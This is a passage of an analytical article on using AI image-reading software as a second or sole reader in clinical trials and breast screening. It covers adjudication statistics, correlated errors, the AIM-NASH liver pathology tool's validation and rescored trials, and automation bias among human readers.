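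Grading endoscopy videos by vote rather than by average avoids scores such as 1.5, which correspond to nothing on a scale of categories. Giving the endoscopist a vote includes the doctor who decides where to steer the camera and how thoroughly to wash the bowel, while off-site readers see only the recording. But endoscopists may also score generously to get their patients into a trial. If software took the off-site reader's vote, no blinded person would see the videos on which the software and the endoscopist agreed. A safer adaptation would give one vote to the software and one to a central reader, with a second central reader to break ties.

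The expected gain comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If three readers judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, then

probability that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that all three readers are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. If each reader is right 80% of the time, the sum is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%.

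The third reader can achieve this by reading only the images on which the other two disagree. The other two are both right on 64% of images, both wrong on 4%, and in disagreement on 32%. The third reader settles four fifths of the disagreements correctly, which adds 25.6 percentage points to the 64%. The absolute gain is greatest when individual readers are right 70% to 80% of the time. Readers who are right 60% of the time reach only 64.8% by voting, and voting lowers accuracy when readers are usually wrong.

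These figures apply to yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient's cancer has progressed. On a scale with four grades, two readers can both be wrong and still disagree. When ten pairs of experts scored 30 colonoscopy videos for Gottlieb and Hussain, the two members of a pair differed about 40% of the time, nearly always by one grade. Gottlieb and Hussain therefore expected to need the extra reader in 30% to 50% of cases. They predicted that accuracy would improve by 7% to 11% in relative terms, and that reading costs would rise by a similar percentage to the number of readings. They based these predictions on the theorem because they had no results from trials that used the scheme.

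Suppose the human reader sees the software's value and copies it. The two values always match, so no case reaches the adjudicator, and the final result is right 80% of the time. The trial has paid for a second reading that adds no accuracy, although its records show perfect agreement.

### When both readings contain the same mistake

Hiding each reader's results from the other prevents copying, but both can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose that 80 of every 100 scans are clear, and each reader is right on 90% of them. The other 20 are difficult, and each reader is right on only 40% of them. Each reader's overall accuracy is still 80%. A majority vote of three such readers raises accuracy on the clear scans to 97.2% but lowers it on the difficult ones to 35.2%, so overall accuracy is 84.8%.

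| Each reader is right on 80% of scans | Cases sent to adjudication | Both readings wrong, so no dispute arises | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 32% | 4% | 89.6% |
| Errors cluster on the same difficult scans | 24% | 8% | 84.8% |
| The human reader copies the software | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Two readers who never saw each other's results but always made the same errors would also produce the last row. A low adjudication rate is therefore hard to interpret without other evidence, because it may mean that both readers are good, that one is copying the other, or that both tend to make the same errors.

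For yes-or-no readings by two equally accurate readers, one formula covers every row:

final accuracy = one reader's accuracy + (share of disputes settled correctly − ½) × share of cases in dispute

In the middle row, the adjudicator settles 70% of disputes correctly, because many of the disputed scans are difficult. The gain is 0.2 × 24%, or 4.8 percentage points. So a second reader improves accuracy only by disagreeing with the first, and only if the adjudicator settles more than half of the disputes correctly.

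In practice, errors seem to cluster. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had software or a radiologist read the mammograms of 220 women, then asked four other radiologists to review each result. The reviewers missed the cancer in 13 of 316 readings (4%) when the first reading had found it, and in 32 of 52 (62%) when the first reading had missed it. If the errors were independent, these percentages would be roughly equal. Anchoring may explain part of the overlap, because the reviewers could see the earlier reader's marks. But most of the missed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, which are hard for anyone to see.

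A critic can add that software learns its mistakes from the specialists it is supposed to check. If most pathologists mistake some kind of harmless cell for a ballooned one, a network trained on their scores will probably do the same. PathAI's correction for individual bias removes differences among its ten pathologists, but it cannot remove an error that all ten share, and the adjudicator may share that error too.

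This is a sound objection to calling the software fully independent, though it also applies to human readers. Two radiologists who took the same course from the same imaging contractor will share some habits. A sponsor needs to know whether the software's errors overlap with a central reader's more than another radiologist's would. Comparing everyone with an expert panel cannot settle this if the panel has the same habits. A better test would use evidence from outside the readings, such as a biopsy or the later course of the disease.

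### Published evidence from drug trials

There is little published evidence for this design in drug trials. *Artificial Intelligence for RECIST-Based Radiologic Treatment Response Assessment in Solid Tumors* (Leszczyńska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of formally validated software that assigns tumour response categories. A search of five databases in December 2025 found four eligible studies, all retrospective. Two of them extracted the response from radiologists' written reports, so only the other two analysed scans.

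One of those, by Liu and colleagues, covered MRI scans of liver metastases from 116 patients at a single centre. The other, by Dahm and colleagues, covered CT scans from 58 patients with melanoma. Both compared the software's categories with radiologists' on existing scans. This is a useful first step, but it does not test a reading process with concealed results and adjudication. The review excluded programs that only measure lesions, so there is more research on parts of the task than these numbers suggest.

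In the melanoma study, people chose the lesions and the software outlined and measured them. If such a program measured the lesions that reader A had already marked, its measurements would be independent, but it would still rely on reader A's choice of lesions and would not detect a new lesion that reader A had overlooked.

Gottlieb and Hussain described a procedure for ulcerative colitis that used human readers, but they gave no performance data. Programs that grade endoscopy videos exist. How useful one would be as a second reader depends on how accurate it is, which videos it gets wrong, and what adjudicators do when it disagrees with a person.

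### Results from breast screening

Breast screening has tested software in this role on a much larger scale. In many countries, two readers examine each mammogram, and a panel decides disputed cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* notes that the second reader may or may not see the first one's decision, so the readings are not always independent. Screening researchers have the outside evidence that drug trials usually lack, because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that readers missed.

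ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of about 55,000 women, came closest to the independent design. Two radiologists and a software program each assessed every mammogram without seeing the others' results, and any mammogram that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. This let researchers compare different pairs of readers on the same women. One radiologist and the software detected 261 cancers, against 250 for the two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The study met its goal of showing that the software was not inferior to a second radiologist, but a difference of 11 cancers is too small to establish that it was better.

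*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the disputes reach real arbitrators. The researchers used stored mammograms from two London screening centres and kept the original first reader's decision for each woman. In one arm they paired it with the original second reader's decision, and in the other with the output of a program made by Google, which also employed several of the researchers. Twenty-two specialists, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. The analysis covered 45,602 women.

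| | Two human readers | One human reader and software |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human readings | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers recalled after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers flagged before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
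| Next-round cancers recalled after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer who were recalled for more tests, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were not recalled. Sensitivity looks low because Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those that caused symptoms between screening visits (interval cancers) and those found at the next visit. The software could replace the second reader without loss on the main measures.

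It also moved work from reading to arbitration. Arbitrations rose by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, Warren and colleagues estimated that reading time would fall by 44% at the first centre and 36% at the second, but on that assumption their published counts give a saving of about a third at each. The program also could not process 8.7% of the original 50,000 women's examinations, for reasons such as breast implants or missing images, and these would still need two human readers.

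MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, is larger and better known, but it tested a different design. According to Lund University, the software assigned mammograms to single or double reading by risk and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, so their readings were not independent of it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with standard double reading. The uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial supports the claim that the new process was no worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Gommers cautions that the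 study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI".

A British breast screening trial called EDITH should provide more direct evidence. Its entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, describes a plan to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres and randomise whole clinic days to standard reading or one of two forms of software support. In one, according to the Health Research Authority, the software checks images after an expert has read them, looking for cancers the expert may have missed. In the other, the software first sorts women by risk. Human arbitrators make the final decisions. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that recruitment has started in Cambridge, but results are years away.

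### Whether the adjudicator should know the source

In Warren and colleagues' study, most of the software's advantage disappeared at arbitration. Before arbitration, a human reader paired with the software flagged about a third of the interval and next-round cancers, more than twice the share flagged by two human readers. Afterwards, the difference was under three percentage points. The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer, including 80 whose cancers ordinary screening had missed.

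The arbitrators knew which opinion came from the software, so prejudice may explain why they rejected its recalls of the 93 women, but misplaced marks may also have contributed. Researchers knew the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of these the software had marked only the wrong places. An arbitrator who checked those marks would have found nothing there, even though the software was right to recall the women. The arbitrators also rejected 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false alarms, so their scepticism was useful overall.

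ScreenTrustCAD gives stronger grounds for suspecting that panels discount software. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that consensus discussions recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged only by the software. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of the radiologists' group and 22% of the software's group had cancer. A panel that recalls only the most convincing cases would be expected to find cancer in a high percentage of them. But multiplying the recall and cancer rates gives about 5 detected cancers per 1,000 flags by a single radiologist and 10 per 1,000 by the software alone. Because the software's flags led to more cancers per flag even though the panels followed them a third as often, the panels may well have dismissed others that were correct.

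The formula above shows how such a preference could cancel the benefit of a second reader. If the independent readers are each right 80% of the time and the adjudicator always sides with the human, the human is right in half the disputes and final accuracy stays at 80%. This is the same accuracy as the human reader alone, even though the trial sends 32% of its cases to a specialist.

Concealing the source would remove this preference, but screening studies often reveal it at the consensus stage. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a prospective study, withheld the software's results from radiologists during their first readings but let them see the results in consensus meetings. Warren and colleagues considered concealment impossible because the software's marks appeared on the images, while the human reader's opinion was on paper. Sossavi and colleagues concealed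 the source by displaying every mark as the same kind of box.

Their experiment also provides the best argument for disclosure. They randomly varied whether the reviewing radiologists knew who or what had made the first reading. Reviewers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. However, this software raised more false alarms than the radiologists, with a specificity of 71.5% against their average of 84.5%, so extra suspicion was likely to help. The same suspicion could do harm if the program were more accurate than the human reader. Disclosure made no visible difference to how often reviewers dismissed a cancer that the software had found, which happened in seven readings with the source disclosed and six with it concealed.

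For a drug trial, concealing which reading came from the software looks like the better default. Adjudicators can still learn about the software's typical failures in training. Another solution, for short scales such as endoscopy grades, is Gottlieb and Hussain's scheme, in which the third reader scores the video without seeing either earlier result and so cannot favour one source over the other.

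Settling a disagreement with a new third reading is harder under RECIST, because the third reader may choose different lesions and produce a sum that matches neither of the first two. The adjudicator therefore usually has to compare the two existing readings, and the platform must make them look alike. A sum of 61.37 mm, or an outline that follows the tumour's edge pixel by pixel, would reveal which reading came from the software.

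### Finding cancer and measuring change

Screening is meant to find cancer, while readers in most drug trials judge whether a known disease has changed. The program in Warren and colleagues' study did not use earlier mammograms. Arbitrators in the software arm had earlier images for about half of their cases, and said the images changed their decision in 60% of those. Software that does not use earlier images can be useful in screening, but RECIST requires readers to compare every visit with the baseline and the smallest sum.

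Disputes would also be more common in trials than in screening. With software as the second reader, 11.6% of women in the London study went to arbitration, while two human readers in the lung cancer trials disagreed at about a third of visits. Most women at screening have nothing suspicious on their mammograms, whereas every patient in a cancer trial has lesions to choose and measure, often close to a threshold. The savings seen in screening may therefore be considerably smaller in a trial.

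Errors also have different consequences in screening and in trials. If the panel recalls a woman by mistake, further tests usually show that she is healthy, whereas a mistaken date of progression enters the trial's analysis uncorrected. A program could also be good at finding tumours but measure them slightly too large after treatment has blurred their edges. That error would hardly matter in screening but could distort a trial's result.

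A sponsor could adapt Warren and colleagues' method to test the design without putting a new trial at risk. Researchers could take a completed trial, replace one of its two archived human readings with the software's, and send the new disagreements to adjudicators who do not know whether a reading came from a person or the software. They could then compare the resulting progression dates and treatment effect with the originals. Repeating the original adjudications under the same conditions would let them separate the effect of the software from that of a new group of adjudicators.

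## The case for software that reads alone

When software serves as an independent second reader, a specialist still reads every image and another settles disagreements. Supporters of fully automated reading would remove both specialists. They argue that a locked algorithm applies the same rule to every patient at every visit, does not tire, and can rescore a whole trial if someone questions the result. They also argue that each correction is a new human judgement, so it brings back some of the variability that the sponsor bought the software to remove. They think people should check that the images are fit to read and deal with those the software cannot handle, but not change the scores.

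AIM-NASH gives the argument some support, because its unedited scores agreed with the expert panel almost as closely as the scores that pathologists had reviewed. But neither its developer, PathAI, nor its regulators propose using it without a pathologist. EMA calls the tool a supplement to the pathologist's review, not a substitute. PathAI's journal report of the validation, *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), also calls for a pathologist to check the results. The evidence for software alone comes from tests in which PathAI left the pathologist out to see how the algorithm behaved.

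Software can also produce measurements that a person could hardly check. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) explains that AIM-NASH first places each feature on a continuous scale and then divides the scale into grades. For steatosis, values from 0 to 1 become grade 0, values from 1 to 2 become grade 1, and so on. A patient whose value falls from 2.9 to 2.1 has improved but stays in grade 2. A trial could count this improvement by analysing the continuous value, but no pathologist could say with confidence that a 2.1 should have been a 2.2.

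A similar argument applies to tumours. *Leveraging AI-Enabled Tumor Assessment Tools on Radiological Images to Evaluate Treatment Effect* (Andrews, Arul and colleagues, 2026) points out that RECIST limits readers to five target lesions for practical reasons. Software could measure every lesion in the body, including the fast-growing one that may determine how long the patient lives. Requiring a radiologist to confirm each measurement would use up much of the time saved.

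### From the image file to the trial's database

If a trial ran AIM-NASH without a pathologist, a biopsy would pass through these steps:

1. A technician scans two stained slides at 40× magnification, one for fat, inflammation and ballooning and one for scar tissue, and checks the scanner.
2. An artefact model finds folds, blurred patches and empty background, and removes them from the analysis. It also measures how much usable tissue remains.
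3. AIM-NASH's other networks map the remaining tissue and grade the four features.
4. The trial platform writes the four grades to the database.

In PathAI's test on small frames cut from slides, when a pathologist saw an artefact, the artefact model had marked it too 97% of the time on one stain and 99% on the other. The pathologists were less consistent with one another. On the scar stain, all three saw an artefact in only 72% of the frames where at least one of them did. The software applies the same standard to every frame, even though specialists disagree about which frames contain artefacts.

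Removing the bad patches does not ensure that enough good tissue remains to score. In an early test on 250 cases, the pathologists judged by consensus that 19 slides with the first stain and 29 with the scar stain could not be scored. AIM-NASH returns a score for almost any slide that contains tissue, so a trial without a pathologist would need a stricter requirement, such as a minimum area of usable tissue.

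The charter also has to say what happens to images that fail. It might include rules like these:

| Problem | How the trial detects it | Rule set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or folded biopsy slide | Usable tissue falls below the minimum area | The laboratory rescans, then restains; if both fail, a blinded pathologist scores the slide |
| Stool hides the bowel wall in an endoscopy video | Too few clear frames | A blinded central reader scores the video or declares it unreadable |
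| CT series with missing slices | Automatic comparison with the scanning protocol | The hospital sends the files again; if it cannot, the visit counts as missing |
| No score, or two scores, for one image | The platform counts the results | Staff rerun the locked version without knowing the treatment |
| New scanner or software version during the trial | Equipment and version logs | Staff test the change on a fixed set of images before using it |

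When PathAI tested AIM-NASH on its trial platform, the platform started the algorithm twice for one sample and displayed both sets of scores. PathAI fixed the fault and repeated the test.

Staff should apply the quality rules before they see any score. Otherwise they could look harder for blur on a slide whose result surprised them. If failed images go to a human reader, the trial measures some patients differently from the rest, so the sponsor should report how many such patients were in each treatment arm.

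### Locked software still changes between versions

AIM-NASH is a locked algorithm, but PathAI has released several versions of it. PathAI gave EMA a history listing versions 1.2.1, 1.3.1 and 1.4, and classed all three changes as low-risk, based partly on tests on a limited number of slides. EMA accepted this, but its qualification covers the tool only as long as PathAI makes no major change. EMA has no procedure for approving smaller changes after qualification, so a drug company must describe them when it applies to market its drug.

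A trial that lasts two years could easily span more than one version of the software. The sponsor can avoid mixing versions by keeping every image file and scoring the whole trial at the end with a single version. Human panels can also re-read a trial, but slowly. According to Pulaski and colleagues, the accelerated approval of resmetirom, a MASH drug, relied on consensus scoring and re-reading to confirm the main endpoints, an approach they call burdensome.

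When scans are rescored, a sponsor who already knows which patients received the drug could try several software versions and report the most favourable result, so the protocol should specify the final version before anyone breaks the blind. It should also specify how to handle patients who qualified for the trial under one version but would not have qualified under the next. The safest rule is to keep them in the analysis, since they have already received the treatment.

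### How repeatable AIM-NASH is

PathAI tested repeatability in three ways. It ran the software several times on the same image file, scanned the same slides on one scanner on three different days, and had three laboratories scan the same slides with their own operators and scanners. The last two tests used about 140 to 145 slides each.

| Average agreement on the exact grade | Same file | Same scanner, three days | Three laboratories | Two pathologists |
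|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 100% | 93% | 86% | 70% |
| Lobular inflammation | 100% | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 100% | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Fibrosis | 100% | 93% | 87% | 62% |

Iyer and colleagues obtained the result for the same file by running the software ten times on each image. The result shows only that the calculation contains no random step.

When the laboratory rescans a slide, the new file differs slightly from the old one, such as in focus. This usually does not change the grade. But if the software's continuous value crosses a grade boundary, for example from 1.99 to 2.01, the grade changes. This is one reason why agreement between scans of the same tissue can fall below 100%.

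In the comparison between laboratories, which most closely resembles a real trial, PathAI aimed to show that AIM-NASH's agreement was above 85% after allowing for statistical uncertainty, but succeeded only for ballooning. PathAI argued that differences in laboratory work probably contributed to the shortfall, but a trial read by software alone would have no pathologist to ask for a new scan. Agreement was higher for the cut-offs that decide who may enter a trial, at 96% for separating fibrosis stages 0 and 1 from the rest and 99% for identifying cirrhosis. However, PathAI added these analyses after the study.

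The disagreements may also have been mostly in one direction. EMA's opinion lists the software's grades for what appear to be the three laboratories' scans of the same 144 slides. The software gave inflammation grade 2 or 3 to 64 slides in the first set, 73 in the second and 78 in the third. If a trial scanned its baseline biopsies in the first laboratory and its follow-up biopsies in the third, inflammation could seem to get worse in patients whose livers had not changed. A sponsor can avoid this by scanning each patient's biopsies on the same machine, preferably in the same session.

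All these tests started from finished glass slides, so they did not measure how the score would change if a technician cut and stained another section, or if the needle had entered a more heavily scarred part of the liver.

The last column of the table makes the software look better than it should, because it compares two different pathologists while the other columns compare one algorithm with itself. A fairer comparison is one pathologist reading the same slide twice. Pulaski and colleagues cite published agreement of 55% to 72% for this, depending on the feature, but EMA thought the study behind those figures looked like a worst case. In PathAI's test of its trial platform, three pathologists scored 159 cases on screen and again on glass two weeks later. Each pathologist's two sets of scores agreed with an average weighted kappa of 0.76 to 0.88, depending on the feature. A similar test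 on another PathAI platform gave 0.44 to 0.81. These kappas cannot be compared directly with the percentages in the table, but they suggest that a careful pathologist can be considerably more consistent than the published figures imply.

Two programs from different companies, like two pathologists, could disagree with each other even if each were perfectly repeatable. A trial's result would then depend on which program the sponsor had licensed. Andrews and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how closely such programs agree when applying RECIST. Friends of Cancer Research, the American advocacy group that convened them, is running a project to find out by giving several programs the same scans.

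### Liver trials that software scored again

PathAI and several drug companies have used AIM-NASH to score completed trials again with no pathologist reviewing the results. Pulaski and colleagues summarise four of these analyses:

| Trial | Original reading | Software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pegbelfermin, phase 2b (FALCON 1) | No statistically significant difference from placebo | A statistically significant difference |
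| Resmetirom, phase 2 | Two manual readers, who each scored the biopsies | Met every endpoint that both manual readers had found to be met |
| Resmetirom, phase 3 | Response rates for MASH resolution and fibrosis improvement | Similar response rates |
| Semaglutide in cirrhosis, phase 2 | More patients improved on the drug than on placebo in fat, inflammation and ballooning | The same pattern, with a lower response on placebo |

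The pegbelfermin result attracts the most interest, because the choice of reader decided whether the trial, FALCON 1, succeeded on its main endpoint. That endpoint counted patients whose fibrosis improved without their MASH getting worse, or whose MASH improved without their fibrosis getting worse, after 24 weeks. EMA notes that the central pathologist's scores also showed signs of an effect, so the two readings differed more in the strength of the effect than in its direction. But in an earlier validation study, FALCON 1 was the trial where the software did worst on steatosis, with a kappa against the expert panel 0.104 lower than that of the manual readers.

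Iyer and colleagues published more detail on a fifth trial, ATLAS, which tested the drugs cilofexor and firsocostat in patients with advanced fibrosis. No treatment had reached statistical significance on the primary endpoint, though patients taking both drugs had improved the most. The software found more responders in that group on every endpoint.

| Endpoint in ATLAS | Responders on both drugs, central reader | Responders on both drugs, software | Odds ratio against placebo, central reader | Odds ratio against placebo, software |
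|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrosis better, MASH no worse | 19% | 27% | 2.2 (0.6 to 7.7) | 2.2 (0.7 to 6.3) |
| MASH resolved, fibrosis no worse | 5% | 24% | Undefined: no responders on placebo | 2.7 (0.8 to 8.8) |
| Activity score at least 2 points lower | 35% | 60% | 5.7 (1.6 to 20.2) | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of responding on the drugs with the odds on placebo, so 1 means no effect. The ranges in brackets show the statistical uncertainty. The software found many more responders on the drugs, but the two odds ratios that can be compared hardly changed.

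This is because the software also found more responders on placebo. For the activity score, its 60% response on the drug and odds ratio of 5.1 imply that about 23% of placebo patients responded, while the central reader's figures imply about 9%. These are rough estimates, because the published ratios may adjust for differences between groups of patients. The gap between drug and placebo was therefore about 37 percentage points with the software and 26 with the central reader, although the odds ratios were about the same. The software's range is narrower because more responders give a more precise estimate. For fibrosis, the result remained well short of statistical significance.

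### Why a clearer drug effect may not be a truer one

EMA concluded from the rescored trials that "results become clearer, without introducing bias". The trials support the claim of clearer results better than the claim of no added bias. Nobody knows how many patients truly responded, so a larger difference between drug and placebo does not by itself show that the software was right.

Supporters would answer that inconsistent reading hides real effects, so a more consistent reader should find effects that a human reader missed. The pegbelfermin result fits that account, but it could also be due to chance, because a small trial close to the threshold for significance can cross it when a few patients change category.

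Third, the treatment may change the tissue's appearance in a way that affects the software's reading. Suppose a drug clears fat from the liver but does nothing else, and 20% of patients in each arm meet the endpoint anyway. Suppose also that, once the fat has gone, the software misses ballooned cells in 10% of treated non-responders and counts those patients as responders. The trial will then report a response rate of 28% on the drug and 20% on placebo, and rerunning the software will give the same result.

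The results of the rescored trials are too inconsistent to settle the matter. Software lowered the placebo response in the semaglutide trial and apparently raised it in ATLAS. When EMA asked about response rates in two other trials, PathAI's analysis showed that both AIM-NASH and manual readers tended to find more responders than the reference reading had.

Checking individual patients against an expert panel is a better test. Iyer and colleagues did this in another phase 2b trial, where three pathologists decided by consensus who had responded. The software's results matched the consensus for 80% of patients on fibrosis improvement, 86% on MASH resolution and 79% on a lower activity score, compared with 80%, 82% and 77% for an average pathologist. The software therefore identified responders about as well as one pathologist, but its fibrosis results still differed from the panel's for roughly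 one patient in five.

Patient outcomes also provide some evidence for the software. In patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis, its continuous scores predicted how long they lived without their disease progressing, so the scores probably reflect something important about the liver. Trials with clinical outcomes would still be needed to establish whether lowering the score with a drug lengthens that time.

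### Tumour scans are a harder case

A biopsy program scores whatever is on the slide, but software that replaced central readers in a cancer trial would have to carry out every step of RECIST, from choosing the targets to noticing new lesions. Andrews and colleagues consider finding, choosing and outlining tumours in line with RECIST one of the biggest challenges, particularly in the abdomen and pelvis, where neighbouring tissues can look alike on a scan. They class software that supports or confirms a human measurement as lower-risk and software that determines an endpoint independently as high-risk. Many of them work for drug or imaging-software companies, so this caution comes largely from within the industry.

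Software is still far from being able to read alone. One of the closest published examples is the program by Liu and colleagues, whose study is one of the few in the review by Leszczyńska and colleagues. The program chose the lesions itself by outlining the liver on an MRI scan and then searching for metastases inside the outline. The researchers tested it on 17 patients held back from the original group and 30 later patients from the same clinical setting. It can't supply a patient's overall RECIST result, because a program that searches only the liver would miss a new tumour in the lung.

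Andrews and colleagues offer one argument for using software more freely in trials than in hospitals. Trials may analyse measurements after patients have finished treatment, so a mistake does not change those patients' care, and software that measures trial endpoints generally does not need FDA clearance as a medical device. However, if a systematic error made an ineffective drug look useful, it would harm patients who took the drug after its approval.

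### One mistake repeated in every patient

The main objection to software that reads alone is that its mistakes do not average out. Two specialists may err in opposite directions, and one specialist may be stricter on some days than on others, so some of their errors can cancel. A locked algorithm that misclassifies a certain kind of scar as healthy tissue will do so in every patient who has it, and enrolling more patients will make the result more precise without correcting the error.

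Supporters reply that a consistent mistake is easier to find and fix. Once PathAI knew that a certain kind of scar caused errors, it could correct the software and rescore every biopsy, whereas nobody can work out later which slides a tired pathologist misjudged. This is a good argument, provided somebody looks for the mistake before the trial results come out.

The sponsor could test the software on the trial's own scanners. Approving a scanner model is not enough, because the three laboratories in PathAI's study all used the same model and still produced different grades for up to 15% of slides. Before enrolment, each laboratory could scan the same set of slides, and the sponsor could check how often the grades differed and whether the differences tended in one direction. The set should include poor slides. Agreement on fibrosis was lower for slides from REGENERATE, one of the trials that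 supplied biopsies for the validation, and PathAI attributed this to faded stains, some of them several years old. Repeating the scans during the trial would show whether a scanner's output had changed over time.

Validation before the trial cannot measure how well the software reads images unlike any it has processed. If a drug works by a new mechanism, biopsies from patients who have taken it may not exist when the software is trained.

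AIM-NASH may be least reliable in the patients who benefit most from a drug, because their fibrosis would improve to stage 0 or 1. MASH trials enrol patients with substantial scarring, so their biopsies contain few examples of mild disease. Of the 1,292 slides used to train the software to stage fibrosis, 231 were at stage 0 or 1. PathAI gave the rarer stages extra weight in training, but readings of them remained the least repeatable. On repeat scans at one laboratory, agreement for stage 1 was 81%. Between laboratories, it was about 70% for stages 0 and 1, based on only 9 and 12 slides respectively.

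The best safeguard is for blinded specialists to read a random sample of images from both arms during the trial, without seeing the software's scores. If a fault affects a share *r* of all images, then

probability that a sample of *n* images contains at least one affected image = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A sample of 150 images has a 95% chance of including at least one affected image if the fault occurs in one image in 50, but only a 26% chance if it occurs in one in 500. The reader also has to recognise the fault. Since two pathologists often give different grades to the same slide, a single disagreement with the software is weak evidence of a fault. A pattern is stronger evidence, for example if the software gives lower grades than the readers on follow-up biopsies but not on baseline ones. Statisticians can also use the sample to correct the estimated effect of the drug.

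PathAI has a similar monitoring plan for AIM-NASH. The company intends to collect cases from screening and follow-up visits, compare the software's scores with a consensus of pathologists, and investigate any marked shift in how often the two differ by one or two points. It will collect extra cases at fibrosis stages 0 and 1, where the training data were limited.

Rare faults also need a targeted search. The platform could flag slides with little usable tissue, or patients whose fibrosis falls from stage 4 to stage 0 within a year. The charter must specify what a specialist may do after finding an error. If the specialist corrects only the flagged scores, most corrections will be to patients with large changes, and similar errors in other patients will remain. To apply one rule to all patients, the sponsor would have to repair the software and rescore the whole trial, or keep the original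 scores and report a second analysis without the affected images.

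## Whether readers correct the software or drift towards it

In confirm-or-correct reading, a specialist protects the trial from the software's errors only by noticing and correcting them. The AIM-NASH validation did not establish how often this happens. Researchers in mammography, pathology and cancer imaging have studied the question more directly. Some deliberately showed readers wrong outputs, and others had the same people read the same images with and without software. In some of these experiments, software made readers more accurate on average but also led them into mistakes they had not made alone.

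### One lesion, three explanations

Suppose a reader working alone would measure a liver lesion at 22 mm, but records 25 mm after the software shows 27 mm. This 3 mm shift could be anchoring, justified reliance or automation bias, and identifying each requires a different comparison.

Anchoring is the pull of a displayed number on a reader's judgement, whether or not the number is accurate. Researchers can detect it without knowing a lesion's true size by showing readers different values for the same lesion. If readers who see 27 mm record 25 mm, and similar readers who see 17 mm record 19 mm, the display is moving their measurements. In *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) gave radiologists random values, which contained no information about the breast and should not have affected their estimates of the chance of cancer.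 The estimates still moved towards those values.

A measurement by good software deserves some weight. If the reader and the software are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best estimate is halfway between their measurements, at 24.5 mm, and a reader who records 25 mm has done nearly the right thing. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites the same halfway benchmark for independent advice, and adds that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. To find out whether reliance is justified, researchers compare errors with and without the software over many lesions of known size. If it is justified, errors should be smaller with the software, and readers should move further towards its accurate measurements than towards its inaccurate ones.

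Automation bias means following the software's output when one's own evidence should have led to a different answer. An example is a reader who records the software's 25 mm for a lesion with a sharp edge that the calipers plainly measure at 22 mm. Researchers measure this bias in cases where the software is wrong, by counting the answers that were right without the software and became wrong with it.

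So anchoring describes the shift, while the other two terms judge it, and that judgement depends on the true size.

| True diameter | Error of the reader alone (22 mm) | Error with the software (25 mm) | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 mm | None | 3 mm too large | It spoiled a correct measurement |
| 24 mm | 2 mm too small | 1 mm too large | It halved the error |
| 27 mm | 5 mm too small | 2 mm too small | It helped, but the reader should have moved further |

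Even the top row doesn't prove poor judgement, because a reader who sensibly trusts a good program will sometimes accept its mistakes, especially when a lesion's edge is blurred. Assessing a reader's judgement requires knowing whether their habits cause more errors than they prevent.

Confirm-or-correct reading never records what the reader would have measured without the software. Researchers have to obtain that measurement from an earlier reading, but readers don't repeat themselves exactly. The same person might measure 22 mm today and 24 mm next month, both times unaided. A careful experiment would therefore include a group that reads twice without the software, so that researchers don't mistake ordinary inconsistency for the software's influence.

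Some researchers define automation bias more loosely. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches a wrong suggestion as automation bias. That includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without the suggestion, so rates from such studies are likely to be too high.

### What the software does not mark

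Psychologists call it an error of commission when a reader accepts a wrong output, and an error of omission when a reader misses something because the software did not mark it. In a cancer trial, a reader could make the first error by accepting the software's measurement of 27 mm for a 22 mm lesion, and the second by overlooking a new metastasis because the program outlined only the old ones. Errors of omission may be harder to prevent, because the reader has no number on the screen to question.

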